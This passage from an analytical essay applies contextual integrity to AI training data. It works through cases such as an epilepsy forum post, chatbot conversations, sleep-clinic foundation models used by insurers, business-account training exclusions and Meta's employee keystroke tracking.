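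Averaging may also have hidden effects if people judge the same recipient differently for different topics. Suppose respondents give ratings ten points higher when a hospital receives conversations about health and ten points lower when it receives conversations about work. If the two topics appear equally often, the hospital's average effect is zero, even though the recipient matters in every scenario. The seven factors can combine in 10,080 ways, and the survey collected 9,000 ratings for appropriateness, too few to show much about any particular combination. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate more complex flows without a greater risk of false positives.

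Another possibility, which the researchers raise, is that people object to any sharing of chatbot conversations, in which case the scenarios would already have been objectionable before the recipient was named. But the same respondents distinguished between uses when asked about them one at a time. Their average willingness to give chatbots access to their chat history was 62.9 out of 100 in return for more personalized answers, but only 26.6 for making their social media posts more popular.

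The survey is therefore good evidence that safeguards matter a little, but weak evidence that recipient and purpose don't matter. It also did not cover a chatbot company training on its own users' messages, since the conversations always went to somebody else. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people's privacy choices, reports that the survey's ratings varied sharply with recipient and purpose, the opposite of what Tran and colleagues found, so later researchers should read the original tables.

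A study planned in 2025 could help identify the norm. In *Exploring Users' Contextual Privacy Perspectives to Support GenAI Governance*, Frik, Alhaidary and colleagues propose to ask weekly users of generative AI about an imaginary tool called ProdigyHub. Each participant would see only one purpose and one sphere of use, either work/school or personal life, which should make the context easier to keep in mind. The researchers would test several protections, including a choice over whether the tool trains on the user's data. They would also ask, separately, whether it is appropriate to scrape public data for training. The results don't appear to have been published yet.

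### What Meta's users say

Surveys about a real company are less artificial than vignettes. In the poll of 1,000 German Meta users that noyb commissioned from the Gallup Institute, only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training (noyb, 2025). The figure was 10% for men and 4% for women. About 27% had not heard of Meta's plans.

noyb uses these figures to dispute Meta's reliance on legitimate interests, which depends partly on what users reasonably expect. The 27% are relevant to that argument, because people who have never heard of a plan can hardly have expected it. The 7% are less relevant. People often expect things they don't want, and they accept some of them, such as taxes. A question about what people want also leaves out those who don't mind either way. The result shows that Meta can't claim its users are enthusiastic, but not that 93% of them consider the training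 wrong.

Interviews can show why people give such answers. In *Surrendering to Powerlesness*, Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (2025) interviewed 20 Latin American Instagram users, half of them living in the EU, about Meta's 2024 plan to train AI on users' posts. The researchers picked examples from each participant's account and asked how acceptable it would be for Meta to train on them.

When participants looked at their own photographs, they generally accepted training on landscapes, food, pets and stock phrases such as "congratulations", but objected to posts that identified them, revealed something private or were specific to their lives. They always found posts showing other people unacceptable, and felt even more uncomfortable if those people were children or had died. One participant said of a family photograph that her own agreement wouldn't cover her mother and grandparents.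 Some participants also found it strange that Meta would return to a post from many years ago.

Participants also objected to training on posts that had taken work to make, because Meta gave them no credit for their effort and creativity. This complaint is about fairness or ownership more than privacy. Researchers who ask only whether a use is "appropriate" would be unable to separate this complaint from the other objections, and an evaluator could then mistake a dispute about credit or payment for a privacy norm.

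Fourteen of the 20 participants opted out, 13 of them during the interview. Eighteen hadn't known that they could opt out. The researchers explained the policy, showed participants the form and helped them fill it in, which may help explain the high rate. The sample is far too small to estimate how many Instagram users would do the same.

### From acceptance to a norm

Even if a larger and better survey found that most people accept training on chatbot messages, that might not establish a norm, because people share a norm only if they broadly agree. In Tran and colleagues' study, ratings of appropriateness had a standard deviation of 31 points, which indicates wide disagreement. In the wearables study, the respondents most protective of their privacy rated the scenarios 1.2 points lower on average than the least concerned. An average can fall in the middle of the scale because everyone is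 undecided or because two groups hold opposite views.

People may also accept a practice because they see no way to stop it. Several of the Instagram users disliked Meta's plan but felt they couldn't leave because their friendships or work depended on the service. One compared Meta to a small boat in a storm, which people board because they would otherwise drown. Of those who didn't opt out, some wanted to improve the models or wait and see, but others didn't believe Meta would honor the request. Gómez Ortega and colleagues call this attitude surrendering to powerlessness, and an evaluator who counted it as approval would reward a company for making its users give up.

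Mistaken beliefs about training are a further problem, because they lead people to rate a different practice from the one the developer is carrying out. One participant had imagined that a model might learn that she preferred pasta to hamburgers, which didn't bother her. Another feared that someone could use a model trained on swimsuit photographs to generate a nude image of her. Respondents who think that a chatbot stores every message will overestimate the risk to a message that appears once in a huge data set. Those who think that models learn only general patterns will overlook what Ronaghi and colleagues extracted from their medical model.

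Researchers could explain the risks in the scenario, but respondents may not read a longer text carefully, as the opt-in experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest. They could instead test what respondents understand and report the answers of well-informed respondents separately, though those respondents may differ from the rest in other ways.

A practice can be wrong even when people accept it knowingly and willingly. When doctors routinely concealed diagnoses, a survey might have found solid support for doing so. The moral assessment is therefore still needed to determine whether a norm found by a survey is legitimate. Critics add that accepted norms tend to shift toward whatever companies already do.

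Survey evidence still matters to the moral assessment. If many people say they would stop describing their symptoms to a chatbot that trains on their conversations, the practice may damage the purposes of health care, even if their beliefs about training are wrong. Researchers would have to check whether people actually behave as they predict. Nearly half of Tran and colleagues' respondents had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, although on average they doubted that their conversations would stay private.

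### Citizen panels

The philosopher Daniel Susser and the political theorist Matteo Bonotti propose instead that small panels of citizens identify norms by deliberating. Such panels usually bring together people from varied backgrounds, often chosen by lot, who hear evidence and question experts before discussing the issue. Citizens are better placed to say what people in their society expect of each other than the expert groups Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggested, and experts can still correct the citizens' mistakes about AI training.

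*Group discussion improves discrimination between privacy contexts* reports two preregistered experiments with 118 people in total. Participants first judged alone whether various kinds of data sharing were acceptable, and their answers barely depended on the context. Some then discussed the scenarios with others, while the rest reconsidered them alone. Discussion led people to distinguish more between contexts than solitary reflection did. LMU's *Talking with peers strengthens critical awareness about sharing learner data* describes a similar result with 60 participants and educational data, possibly from one of the same experiments.

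These findings also suggest another reason for the flat ratings in Tran and colleagues' survey. People answering alone about an unfamiliar practice may not form a settled view until they have to explain themselves to others. But the additional distinctions people draw in a group aren't necessarily the right ones, because a confident speaker can sway the group, and whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing can influence the result.

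A panel could consider the case the vignettes left out. Its members could hear from people with epilepsy, a neurologist and a chatbot developer, learn how often models reproduce messages from their training data, and then discuss whether the developer may train on what patients type. They would have time to ask about the sister mentioned in a message, or what happens when the company releases the model's weights.

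But a panel that has learned all this no longer represents current public opinion. Its conclusion would show what a group of citizens would endorse after careful thought, which might be a view most users have never held. If applying contextual integrity means finding entrenched norms, the panel may be describing a norm that doesn't exist yet. Its findings would therefore be more useful in the moral assessment, where an evaluator needs reasons for and against a practice, than in the earlier step of establishing which norms already exist.

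## Public posts, chatbot conversations and health records: three cases worked through

Developers rarely have a citizen panel's verdict, so an evaluator usually has to reason from norms people already follow. The patient with epilepsy may have left information on an open forum, in a chatbot's logs and in a clinic's records, and each place has different norms.

### A post in an open support forum

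The patient describes the failing drug on a forum for people with epilepsy, using a pseudonym. Anyone can read the forum without an account. A crawler copies the whole site, and a developer adds it to the pre-training data for a general-purpose chatbot.

| Parameter | Members read the post | A developer trains on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The forum's operator, whose site the crawler copies |
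| Recipient | People who want to read about epilepsy | The developer, and later users if the model reveals anything |
| Information type | Symptoms, diagnosis, medication | The same |
| Transmission principle | Posted to give and get help | Copied in bulk without asking |

The forum is much like a support group that lets strangers listen. Members expect other people to read their posts, learn from them and pass on useful advice, but not to take someone's story to an employer or republish it elsewhere. This norm is probably unwritten, but habits such as using pseudonyms are evidence for it. Training a model on the posts changes the recipient and the transmission principle, so it is a prima facie violation of contextual integrity.

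### "It was public"

The usual defense of training on the patient's post is that it was public. *The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of that word. It can describe how widely known or easily seen something is, mean that an authority has opened a document to everyone (as with a court record), or simply mean "not private". Anyone could find the patient's post, but perhaps only a few hundred people have. No authority has opened it for general use. A developer who calls it "not private" is assuming what needs to be shown.

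American courts have sometimes protected information that was already accessible. When reporters asked the FBI for its compilations of people's criminal records, they argued that the contents were already public. The Supreme Court found a privacy interest because there was "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerized summary in one place. Solove and Hartzog see the same problem in scraping. The comparison fits Clearview, which built its database to identify particular people, better than it fits a training set that nobody uses to look up a patient.

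The digital rights group EFF has argued that scraping is just automated browsing, since the software sees what a human visitor could see. Solove and Hartzog reply that scale changes the risk, because people rely on how hard it is to collect information by hand. For example, someone who takes out the trash in pajamas is counting on few people passing by. The patient could expect other people with epilepsy, and perhaps a curious neighbor, to read the post, but not software that copies every post on every forum. A rule that allowed training only on text meant for the public wouldn't settle this case, because the patient meant the post for some strangers but not all.

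Mussgnug criticizes detachment from social contexts, which happens easily with scraped text because an epilepsy forum, a newspaper and a recipe site all end up as "web data". Mussgnug recommends a "measured conservatism", which allows developers to depart from an established norm but requires them to justify it.

### The case for permitting it

The developer has a good case that training serves the forum's purposes better than the old norm does. The patient wrote the post to help strangers with the same illness, and a chatbot trained on it may help far more of them than the forum could. Patients describe experiences that a textbook's list of side effects leaves out, such as what it is like when a drug stops working, so models trained without such forums would probably understand people with epilepsy less well. The model is also unlikely to repeat a post that appeared once among trillions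 of words. The developer wants to learn how people write about epilepsy and has no interest in this particular patient.

Solove and Hartzog criticize scraping but oppose a total ban. Search engines depend on scraping, and so do many journalists and researchers. A ban would favor large platforms, which could still train on their own users' posts while smaller competitors had nothing comparable. If only some countries imposed it, models would learn mostly from people in the others. These are strong reasons against a general ban, but they don't show that any particular forum belongs in a training set.

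The arrangement could also harm the forum. Crawlers that gather data for other purposes don't help new members find the forum, as a search engine's crawler does. If people with epilepsy ask a chatbot instead of visiting the forum, fewer members will be there to answer newcomers. Members may also write less openly once they know developers copy their posts. Both effects are uncertain, but either would damage the mutual help the forum exists to provide.

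On balance, the developer can justify training on the post if it removes usernames and contact details, tests whether the model reproduces posts, and leaves out forums whose operators object to crawling. Operators usually state this objection in a file called robots.txt, which many crawlers obey although it has no legal force. Because the operator controls that file, members need their own way to keep their posts out of future training sets. A forum that requires a login and promises privacy is different, because scraping it would break that promise. Solove and Hartzog report that the Dutch data protection authority lists private forums among the places companies may not scrape.

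Solove and Hartzog would permit the mass scraping of personal data only when it is necessary for the public interest and there are safeguards against harm and exploitation. Companies could still make a profit, but they would have to show benefits to others. The maker of a general chatbot might find this test easier to pass than contextual integrity, because it could count benefits anywhere in society, whereas contextual integrity gives particular weight to effects on the forum.

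This training fails the consent test because nobody asked the patient. The forum could add a consent clause to its terms and then sell the posts, but Solove and Hartzog consider most such consent fictional. The training would pass a differential privacy test if ε were small and the patient's illness came up in few passages, even if the forum had disallowed crawling.

### A chatbot conversation about an illness

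The patient might instead type the message into a general-purpose chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and suggests what to raise with the neurologist. The company that runs the chatbot then trains its next model on the conversation. The patient chose to send the message to this company, so the company's receiving it is not obviously a problem. It is harder to say what the company may do with the message, because surveys haven't settled the norm. An evaluator can start from older practices that resemble a chatbot conversation.

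| Parameter | Telling a confidant | Using a search engine | Using a word processor | Training on the chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Recipient | A doctor, counselor or close friend | The search company | The software supplier, if it stores the document | The chatbot company, and later users if the model reveals anything |
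| Information type | The whole story, including fears | A few words about symptoms | A letter about the illness | The whole story |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | To find pages and improve the results | Only to provide the service | Under terms that allow training unless the patient objects |

### Confidant, search engine or software supplier?

**Mental health chatbots.** Therapists are scarce and expensive, and Mussgnug describes companies whose mental health chatbots promise something comparable to traditional therapy. These companies then share users' data in ways that would be unacceptable for a therapist. In a 2022 report, the Mozilla Foundation called the industry's practices a "data harvesting bonanza". Mussgnug considers the sharing a breach of the norms of therapy, even though nobody enforces American health privacy rules against such products.

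Mussgnug argues that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot must respect the norms of every context in which people use it, or justify departing from them. This would include therapy, even if the developer never promised it. People also move between work, friends and church, and are still expected to follow the norms of each. If the company is like a confidant, it may not train on the patient's conversation by default. A doctor may learn from a patient's case but may not give a publisher a transcript of the appointment. The company would need the patient's specific agreement, and would still have to stop the model from repeating the conversation to others.

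Search companies have long used people's queries to improve their results. If a chatbot is best compared to a search engine, training on conversations is a much smaller departure, because in both cases the company uses what one person typed to serve the next person better. The main condition is that other users can't find out what the patient typed. The company could meet it by using differential privacy or, less reliably, by testing whether anyone can extract conversations from the model. But a familiar practice isn't necessarily legitimate. Many people may have accepted it only because they didn't know about it, and library patrons would expect a librarian to keep quiet about a search for books on epilepsy.

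**A software supplier.** If the patient writes to the neurologist in a word processor, the supplier may store the letter and perhaps examine it to fix a fault. The patient doesn't expect the supplier to build other products from it. In 2023 the videoconferencing company Zoom changed its terms so that users agreed to AI training on their data, then backed down after public criticism, according to Solove and Hartzog. One controversy doesn't prove a norm, but it suggests that many people expect a company that carries their conversations not to train AI on them. It is hard to see why a patient's account of an illness should get less protection than business customers' data, which OpenAI and Anthropic leave out of training by default.

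The confidant and supplier models both rule out training on this conversation by default, but only the supplier model would also rule out training on a request for a soup recipe. A confidant has no duty to keep a recipe secret, but a supplier shouldn't build products from a customer's documents, whatever they contain.

The patient's conversation seems most like talking to a confidant. The patient explained a problem at length, answered questions about it and hoped for advice, as people do with a doctor or a friend. Asking a single factual question, such as the usual dose of a drug, is more like using a search engine.

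A company may try to benefit from both models. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that Apthorpe warned the 2026 symposium about "context gaming", in which organizations shape users' expectations to make a questionable flow seem acceptable, for instance through manipulative design. A company would do this if it marketed its chatbot as a sympathetic listener but wrote its terms as if it ran a search engine. An evaluator should judge the company by the role it encourages users to rely on.

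The choice is easier when a clinic supplies the chatbot. Thalia Viranda and colleagues told the symposium about a voice assistant for older people receiving care at home. To reduce privacy risks, they limited how far it adapts to each user. Many of the assistants now entering health care were designed for consumers. Once a clinic provides one, patients reasonably treat it as part of their care, and its maker can't rely on its consumer terms.

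Training on the patient's conversation would give the company realistic examples of what patients ask, and later patients might get better answers. The patient would bear the risk of exposure, which is greater than for the forum post if the company uses conversations late in training, when models retain more of their data. Patients who know this may leave out an embarrassing symptom and get worse advice. Training on such conversations by default is therefore wrong. It could be acceptable if the company asked for permission separately and clearly, gave the same service to people who refused, removed details about relatives and tested the model for leaks.

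The three tests give the most clearly different answers when a patient refuses to let the company train on a conversation. The consent test forbids the training, while differential privacy permits it if the guarantee covers everything the patient wrote. Under contextual integrity, the refusal settles the question if the company counts as a confidant or a supplier, but may not if it counts as a search engine.

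### A night in a sleep clinic

A patient's doctor orders a night in a sleep clinic, where sensors record brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing. The clinic uses the recording to make a diagnosis. Researchers later combine the recording with thousands of others to train a model that can detect disease.

The sleep model that Yeh, Hanley and Shvartzshnaider discussed at the 2026 symposium is of this kind. They asked where its training data came from, how the data moved between institutions, and what obligations came with data collected under different rules. They presented these as open questions for contextual integrity.

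In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, SleepFM. They trained it on more than 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people, then used health records from Stanford's sleep clinic to teach it which patients later developed which diseases. Given one night's recording and a patient's age and sex, SleepFM could predict 130 conditions with reasonable accuracy. For dementia, it correctly ranked two patients by risk about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

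| Parameter | The clinic makes a diagnosis | Researchers train a model | An insurer uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | Thousands of past patients | A person applying for insurance |
| Sender | The patient | The clinic | The applicant or a clinic |
| Recipient | The patient's doctor | Medical researchers | The insurer |
| Information type | One night's recording | Recordings without names, linked to later diagnoses | A recording and the disease risks predicted from it |
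| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Under research rules and data agreements | As a condition of getting insurance |

Medical norms have long allowed researchers to study patients' records if they have suitable permission and protect patients' identities. The ethics statement for another sleep model, *SleepXA* (2026), relies on this norm. It cites the approval and consent obtained for the original studies, the removal of identifying details and the researchers' compliance with data agreements. These are good reasons to think the researchers obtained the recordings properly, but the statement doesn't address what other people may do with the finished model.

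That omission matters more than it used to. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that older models needed labeled examples. Developers could use recordings labeled for seizures to build a seizure detector and not much else, so even vague consent to "future research" led to fairly predictable uses. A foundation model learns general patterns from unlabeled recordings, and developers can then adapt it to tasks nobody had in mind when the clinic made the recordings. Some of the Stanford recordings date from 1999. Patients who came about their sleep could hardly have expected researchers to use the recordings to predict dementia and death. Still, researchers were using them to improve health care, so this is a smaller departure than in the other two cases.

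SleepFM also combines data from people who may have agreed to different terms. Its training data includes data from Stanford's patients, participants in two research studies, and recordings that a company, BioSerenity, supplied from sleep laboratories across the United States. Hanley and colleagues recommend that developers who mix data sets follow the strictest set of terms for now. They also recommend against using older data sets whose terms didn't anticipate this kind of training, unless developers get further authorization or have a strong justification.

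Patients have much to gain from models trained on health records. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* reports that sleep apnea alone affects nearly a billion people, and that clinics often reduce a night's recording to one index of interrupted breathing. A model that used the rest of the recording might catch serious diseases early. But the improvement over simpler methods can be modest. SleepFM, the paper's model, ranked patients' risk of death correctly 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a model that used only age, sex, body mass index and race or ethnicity.

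Patients could lose some privacy when researchers use their recordings, because brain activity can identify a person much as a fingerprint does. Hanley and colleagues imagine a company that sells brain-sensing headbands and trains a model on its customers' recordings together with a public epilepsy archive. The company might discover that a customer had taken part in the epilepsy study. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a brain foundation model, but similar attacks have worked on models trained on brain scans. Companies already combine their own recordings with those from other sources. Emotiv, for example, trained a model on a hospital's recordings and its own.

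Training a diagnostic model directly serves the purposes of health care, and patients bear a fairly small risk if the researchers are careful. It is therefore appropriate under these conditions:

- The original terms allow it, or an ethics committee approves the new use.
- The researchers test whether the model has memorized individual patients. This includes checking its internal representations as well as its outputs, as *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* proposes.
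- They give access only to hospitals and researchers who agree to use the model for medical purposes.
- Clinics tell new patients that researchers may train general-purpose models on their recordings.

A strict consent test would exclude many of the older recordings, since nobody in 1999 could have agreed specifically to this use. Differential privacy would let researchers use them all, with some loss of accuracy. It would also require noise even if the model never left the hospital, whereas contextual integrity might not require it in that case.

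### When an insurer uses the model

Suppose the worry Yeh, Hanley and Shvartzshnaider raised comes true, and an insurer gets a copy of the model and asks each applicant for a night's recording. The model's weights haven't changed, but the information has moved from health care to insurance, and the people most affected may never have been in the training data.

The insurer can argue that it already asks applicants about their age, smoking and known illnesses. Better predictions would let healthier people pay less and stop people who know they are at high risk from buying insurance at everyone else's expense. But an applicant can't hide dementia that nobody has diagnosed. The insurer would know more about the applicant's future than the applicant does, and could refuse the people who most need insurance.

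The practice would also damage the context that supplied the recordings. If one night in a sleep clinic could raise a patient's premiums, some people with sleep apnea would avoid the clinic and go untreated. Researchers would then have fewer recordings to build better models with. The insurer's use therefore fails the assessment for much the same reason as the doctor's message to the employer.

Roemmich, Schaub and Martin would add a minimum standard to contextual integrity. In Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider's summary, the three argue that a gain in one basic human capability can't make up for a loss in another, particularly for people who are already close to the minimum. By this standard, the model's better diagnoses for thousands of patients wouldn't justify leaving others without health insurance.

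The conclusion would be different for an insurer that had to accept everyone at the same price and used the predictions only to invite people for screening. That use serves health care, and it could be appropriate if the predictions did not affect anyone's coverage.

It is less clear whether the first insurer's conduct makes the original training wrong. Researchers have a good defense if they limited access and their model was stolen, but a weaker one if they put it online for anyone to download, because moving information between contexts is normal in research, as Huang and Waeiss found in the Stanford proposals. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider add that those proposals often considered only the risk that someone would identify a participant. The insurer could harm applicants without identifying anyone in the training data, so researchers who considered only that risk would miss this harm.

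Participants at the symposium also stressed that later users aren't necessarily malicious. Another hospital might want the model, for example, so researchers need to say which uses they will allow. But controlling access to the model may not be enough, because an insurer with enough recordings could cheaply train its own. Thapa and colleagues completed SleepFM's main training in about 15 hours on a single chip. Clinics would therefore have to keep the recordings from insurers as well.

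With a small ε, the model reveals almost nothing about past patients in either the hospital's case or the insurer's, so differential privacy can't distinguish the two. Consent distinguishes them only in part. Patients who agreed to medical research did not agree to insurance pricing, but an applicant who needs coverage will probably sign whatever the insurer requires. Once most applicants have signed, the insurer can treat a refusal as a sign of bad health.

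## Company data: confidential records, employees and clients

Companies keep employees' sick notes and appraisals, along with source code, contracts and years of internal messages. AI developers want such records because they show how people do office work. Before supplying them, a company has to consider its own secrets, the people its files describe, and any professional duties, such as a lawyer's duty to keep a client's confidences.

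### Which company secrets the theory covers

As Nissenbaum (2007) describes it, contextual integrity covers only personal information, so the subject of every information flow is a person. A sorting routine in a company's source code isn't about anyone, so copying it can't violate a privacy norm, however valuable the code is.

An evaluator could extend contextual integrity to company data by treating the company as the information subject. If a supplier passes a customer's price list to a competitor despite a nondisclosure agreement, the evaluator can easily name the sender, the recipient, the information type and the broken transmission principle. The moral assessment is harder to extend, because a company has no private life and no feelings to hurt. It has a commercial interest in secrecy, which should sometimes give way, for instance when an employee reports that a product is dangerous.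 The extended theory would give people who draft contracts a useful checklist, but it would add little to the existing reasons for honoring contracts.

A company's own secrets are protected mainly by contract and trade-secret law. Trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a public model reveals such a secret, the company may lose this protection permanently.

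Company files mix company secrets with personal information. Source code may include programmers' names, or real customers' records that someone used as test data. A contract may state what one of the signatories earns. Internal messages are largely about people, and may include details such as who is ill or who may lose their job. Contextual integrity applies directly to all of this personal information, even if the company labels it "company data".

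Contextual integrity partly explains professional duties of confidentiality. When a client tells a lawyer about a divorce, the theory explains the lawyer's duty much as it explains a doctor's. A lawyer owes the same duty to a corporation planning a merger, but in that case it depends on professional rules and law rather than privacy.

| Interest | Example in a law firm's files | Does contextual integrity govern it? | Who can usually give permission |
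|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's secrets | Its pricing and in-house software | No, contract and trade-secret law do | The firm |
| People described in the files | An employee's epilepsy | Yes, alongside privacy law | The person described, within limits |
| Professional duty | What a client tells a lawyer | Only if the information is about a person | The client |

When nobody has signed a confidentiality agreement, the law can come close to contextual integrity. Hartzog (2012), in *The Life Death and Revival of Implied Confidentiality*, lists context and the nature of the information among the important factors in disputes over implied confidentiality.

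### Can a company give permission for its clients and staff?

Suppose a law firm lets a developer train on its files. The argument that the firm's permission is enough goes roughly like this:

1. The firm holds the files lawfully.
2. Whoever holds files lawfully may decide who else uses them.
3. Clients and employees knew the firm would keep files about them, and they could have gone elsewhere.
4. The developer therefore doesn't need anyone else's permission.

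A firm usually holds its files lawfully but may not fully control them. Slack, a workplace messaging service, blocked other software companies from searching or storing customers' messages, even with the customers' permission, according to McLaughlin and Palazzolo in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a firm holding files may decide who uses them. A doctor lawfully holds a patient's diagnosis but may not send it to the patient's employer. Likewise, an employee hands in a sick note to get sick pay, and a client describes a divorce to get advice. The firm received the information on those terms, so it can waive only its own objection to training, not the employee's or the client's.

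Companies routinely pass personal data to accountants, payroll services and storage providers without asking each person. The norms allow this because those recipients are working for the firm, on the task for which people supplied the information. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that uses the files to improve its own product. It does apply to some training, such as training a model to do the firm's own work, so a firm can permit that without asking each person.

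People probably could not have gone elsewhere, either. A client may be able to choose among lawyers, but few clients know which software a lawyer uses, let alone its terms. An employee who refuses may risk losing their job. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they accept how their data is used. At the 2026 symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarize, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty presented interviews with 19 high school students about software their schools required. They suggested that students who seemed to accept the software's data practices may only have been complying. In Shore Ingber and Andalibi's survey about AI inferences, people who felt more resigned about their data rated the data flows as less appropriate overall.

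The firm's permission is therefore necessary, and for code and price lists it is sufficient. Training on information about clients and staff must also fit the terms on which they supplied it, or they must agree themselves and be free to refuse. OpenAI lets organizations that build its models into their own products share the inputs and outputs for training. An administrator who turns this setting on may share what thousands of people typed without checking those terms or asking those people to agree.

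### What business accounts exclude

OpenAI and Anthropic use account type to decide whose data to exclude from training by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* excludes data from the business versions of ChatGPT and from the API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover its coding assistant, Claude Code, when someone uses it through a consumer account. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* kept consumer and commercial accounts separate in July 2026.

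Since April 24, 2026, GitHub, which stores programmers' code, has trained on individual customers' use of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. The data includes prompts, suggestions, code snippets and their context, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub doesn't train on the code stored in private repositories, but it may train on snippets that Copilot handles while someone works in one, and those could include a company's secrets. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub made the change because training on Microsoft employees' data had led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions in internal tests.

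Atlassian sells software for tracking tasks (Jira), sharing documents (Confluence) and handling support tickets (Jira Service Management). It previously used a customer's data only to improve that customer's own service, but since August 17 it has used the data to improve its products for everyone. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* separate content, such as pages and comments, from metadata, such as a page's complexity or search phrases that many customers use.

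| Supplier | Uses by default | Doesn't use by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for individuals | Business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT, and the API |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, unless the user turns training off | Commercial services, including Claude for Work and the API |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Copilot Business and Enterprise |
| Atlassian | Metadata on all plans, and content on Free and Standard | Content on Premium and Enterprise |

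Atlassian's customers can opt out of AI training on their content on any plan, but only Enterprise customers can opt out of training on their metadata. The other plans fall short of EFF's standard that people should always be able to opt out of training.

### Is the price of an account morally relevant?

A supplier could defend these differences as a fair trade, in which people who pay less contribute data instead. Contextual integrity doesn't rule this out, since "bought" and "sold" are among Nissenbaum's transmission principles. A student who gets a free coding assistant and lets the supplier learn from a hobby project makes a reasonable bargain. But several of the plans in the left-hand column cost money. More importantly, people can only trade what is theirs. If a small law firm saves money with a cheaper plan, its clients lose some protection and may get nothing in return.

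A better defense is that businesses hold other people's secrets, so the type of account is a guide, though a very rough one, to how sensitive the data is. Honicon, a consultancy, points out that a small law firm on Atlassian's Standard plan may keep sensitive client matters in Jira, while a large corporation with less sensitive data gets protection by default. The law firm can narrow this gap in protection by turning off the use of its content, but someone there has to know about the setting, and the firm still can't refuse the use of its metadata.

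Suppliers can sort customers by context rather than by price. Atlassian takes no data from organizations that it supports under HIPAA, from government customers or from some financial firms, whatever they pay. According to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI excludes ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers from training by default. A supplier that can do this for hospitals could do it for law firms too. It could then charge customers more for extra features without giving the clients of lower-paying customers less protection.

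### A personal account at work

If a junior lawyer pastes a client's letter into a personal ChatGPT account to get a summary, OpenAI may train on the letter unless the lawyer has opted out. Even after opting out, a lawyer who clicks the thumbs-up button under the summary allows OpenAI to use the whole conversation. The lawyer accepted these terms, but only the client could waive the duty of confidentiality. The lawyer may have breached that duty by sending the letter to a company the firm hadn't approved, whether or not OpenAI trains on it.

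Some employers restrict how staff use AI tools that may train on company data. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only through university-managed licenses. Staff may use a personal plan for that code only if they have turned training off and obtained prior written approval.

Such rules depend on employees admitting what they use. In another presentation at the 2026 symposium, Smirity Kaushik, Shiza Ali and Adam Aviv discussed findings that colleagues may think less of workers who disclose that AI helped them. Workers therefore have a reason to use a personal account and keep quiet about it. An employee who exposes company data by ignoring a clear rule is mainly to blame, but the employer shares the blame if it expects people to work as fast as AI allows and doesn't give them a suitable account.

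### Capturing employees' keystrokes

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for AI training. The software would run on a list of work-related apps and websites and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). Meta wanted models that could use a computer as office workers do, including choosing from dropdown menus. It told employees in a memo that they could help just by doing their daily work (Fortune, 2026).

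At first, Meta employees couldn't opt out of having their keystrokes tracked. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. Toohey (2026) writes in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that in early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. More than 1,800 people eventually signed a petition to end the program.

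A Meta engineer discovered that recordings from the company's employee tracking program, including private conversations, were accessible across the company. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta was pausing the program by June 22. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that Meta would make participation optional if the program returned. The company hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data.

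Employees accept security monitoring of their work computers, for instance to catch intruders, as part of keeping the company safe. Recording them to teach software their jobs serves a different purpose that may work against them. It is therefore a prima facie violation that Meta had to justify, even though Meta could argue that employers have long monitored work computers and that the data never left the company. Better AI agents are a real benefit, but Meta could probably have obtained similar recordings from paid volunteers, so it had little reason to make everyone take part.

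The pause button was also a weak safeguard. An employee can pause the recording before opening a bank statement but can't anticipate a colleague's message about an epilepsy diagnosis, and the colleague can't pause someone else's recording. The exposure inside Meta shows why an evaluator shouldn't treat a company as a single recipient. A message to one teammate became available to people in other departments, which is a wrongful disclosure even if no outsider saw it.

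### Files from past jobs and closed companies

OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training data company, have asked contractors to upload real work from their current or previous jobs. WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* reports that OpenAI wanted the files to evaluate its models against human performance. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says they were also for training. WIRED's narrower account is more reliable because WIRED saw records from both companies. A model is much less likely to repeat a document that OpenAI uses only for testing, but OpenAI has received the employer's document in either case.

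A contractor is less able than a firm to give permission to use work files, because the contractor usually doesn't own them and can't speak for the clients they describe. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information themselves and offered a tool to help. Storyboard18 reports that legal experts warned this relies on contractors to recognize what is confidential. A contractor may delete a client's name but not realize that a pricing method is a trade secret, or that the facts of a project identify the client. It would be safer to ask contractors to invent a similar task.

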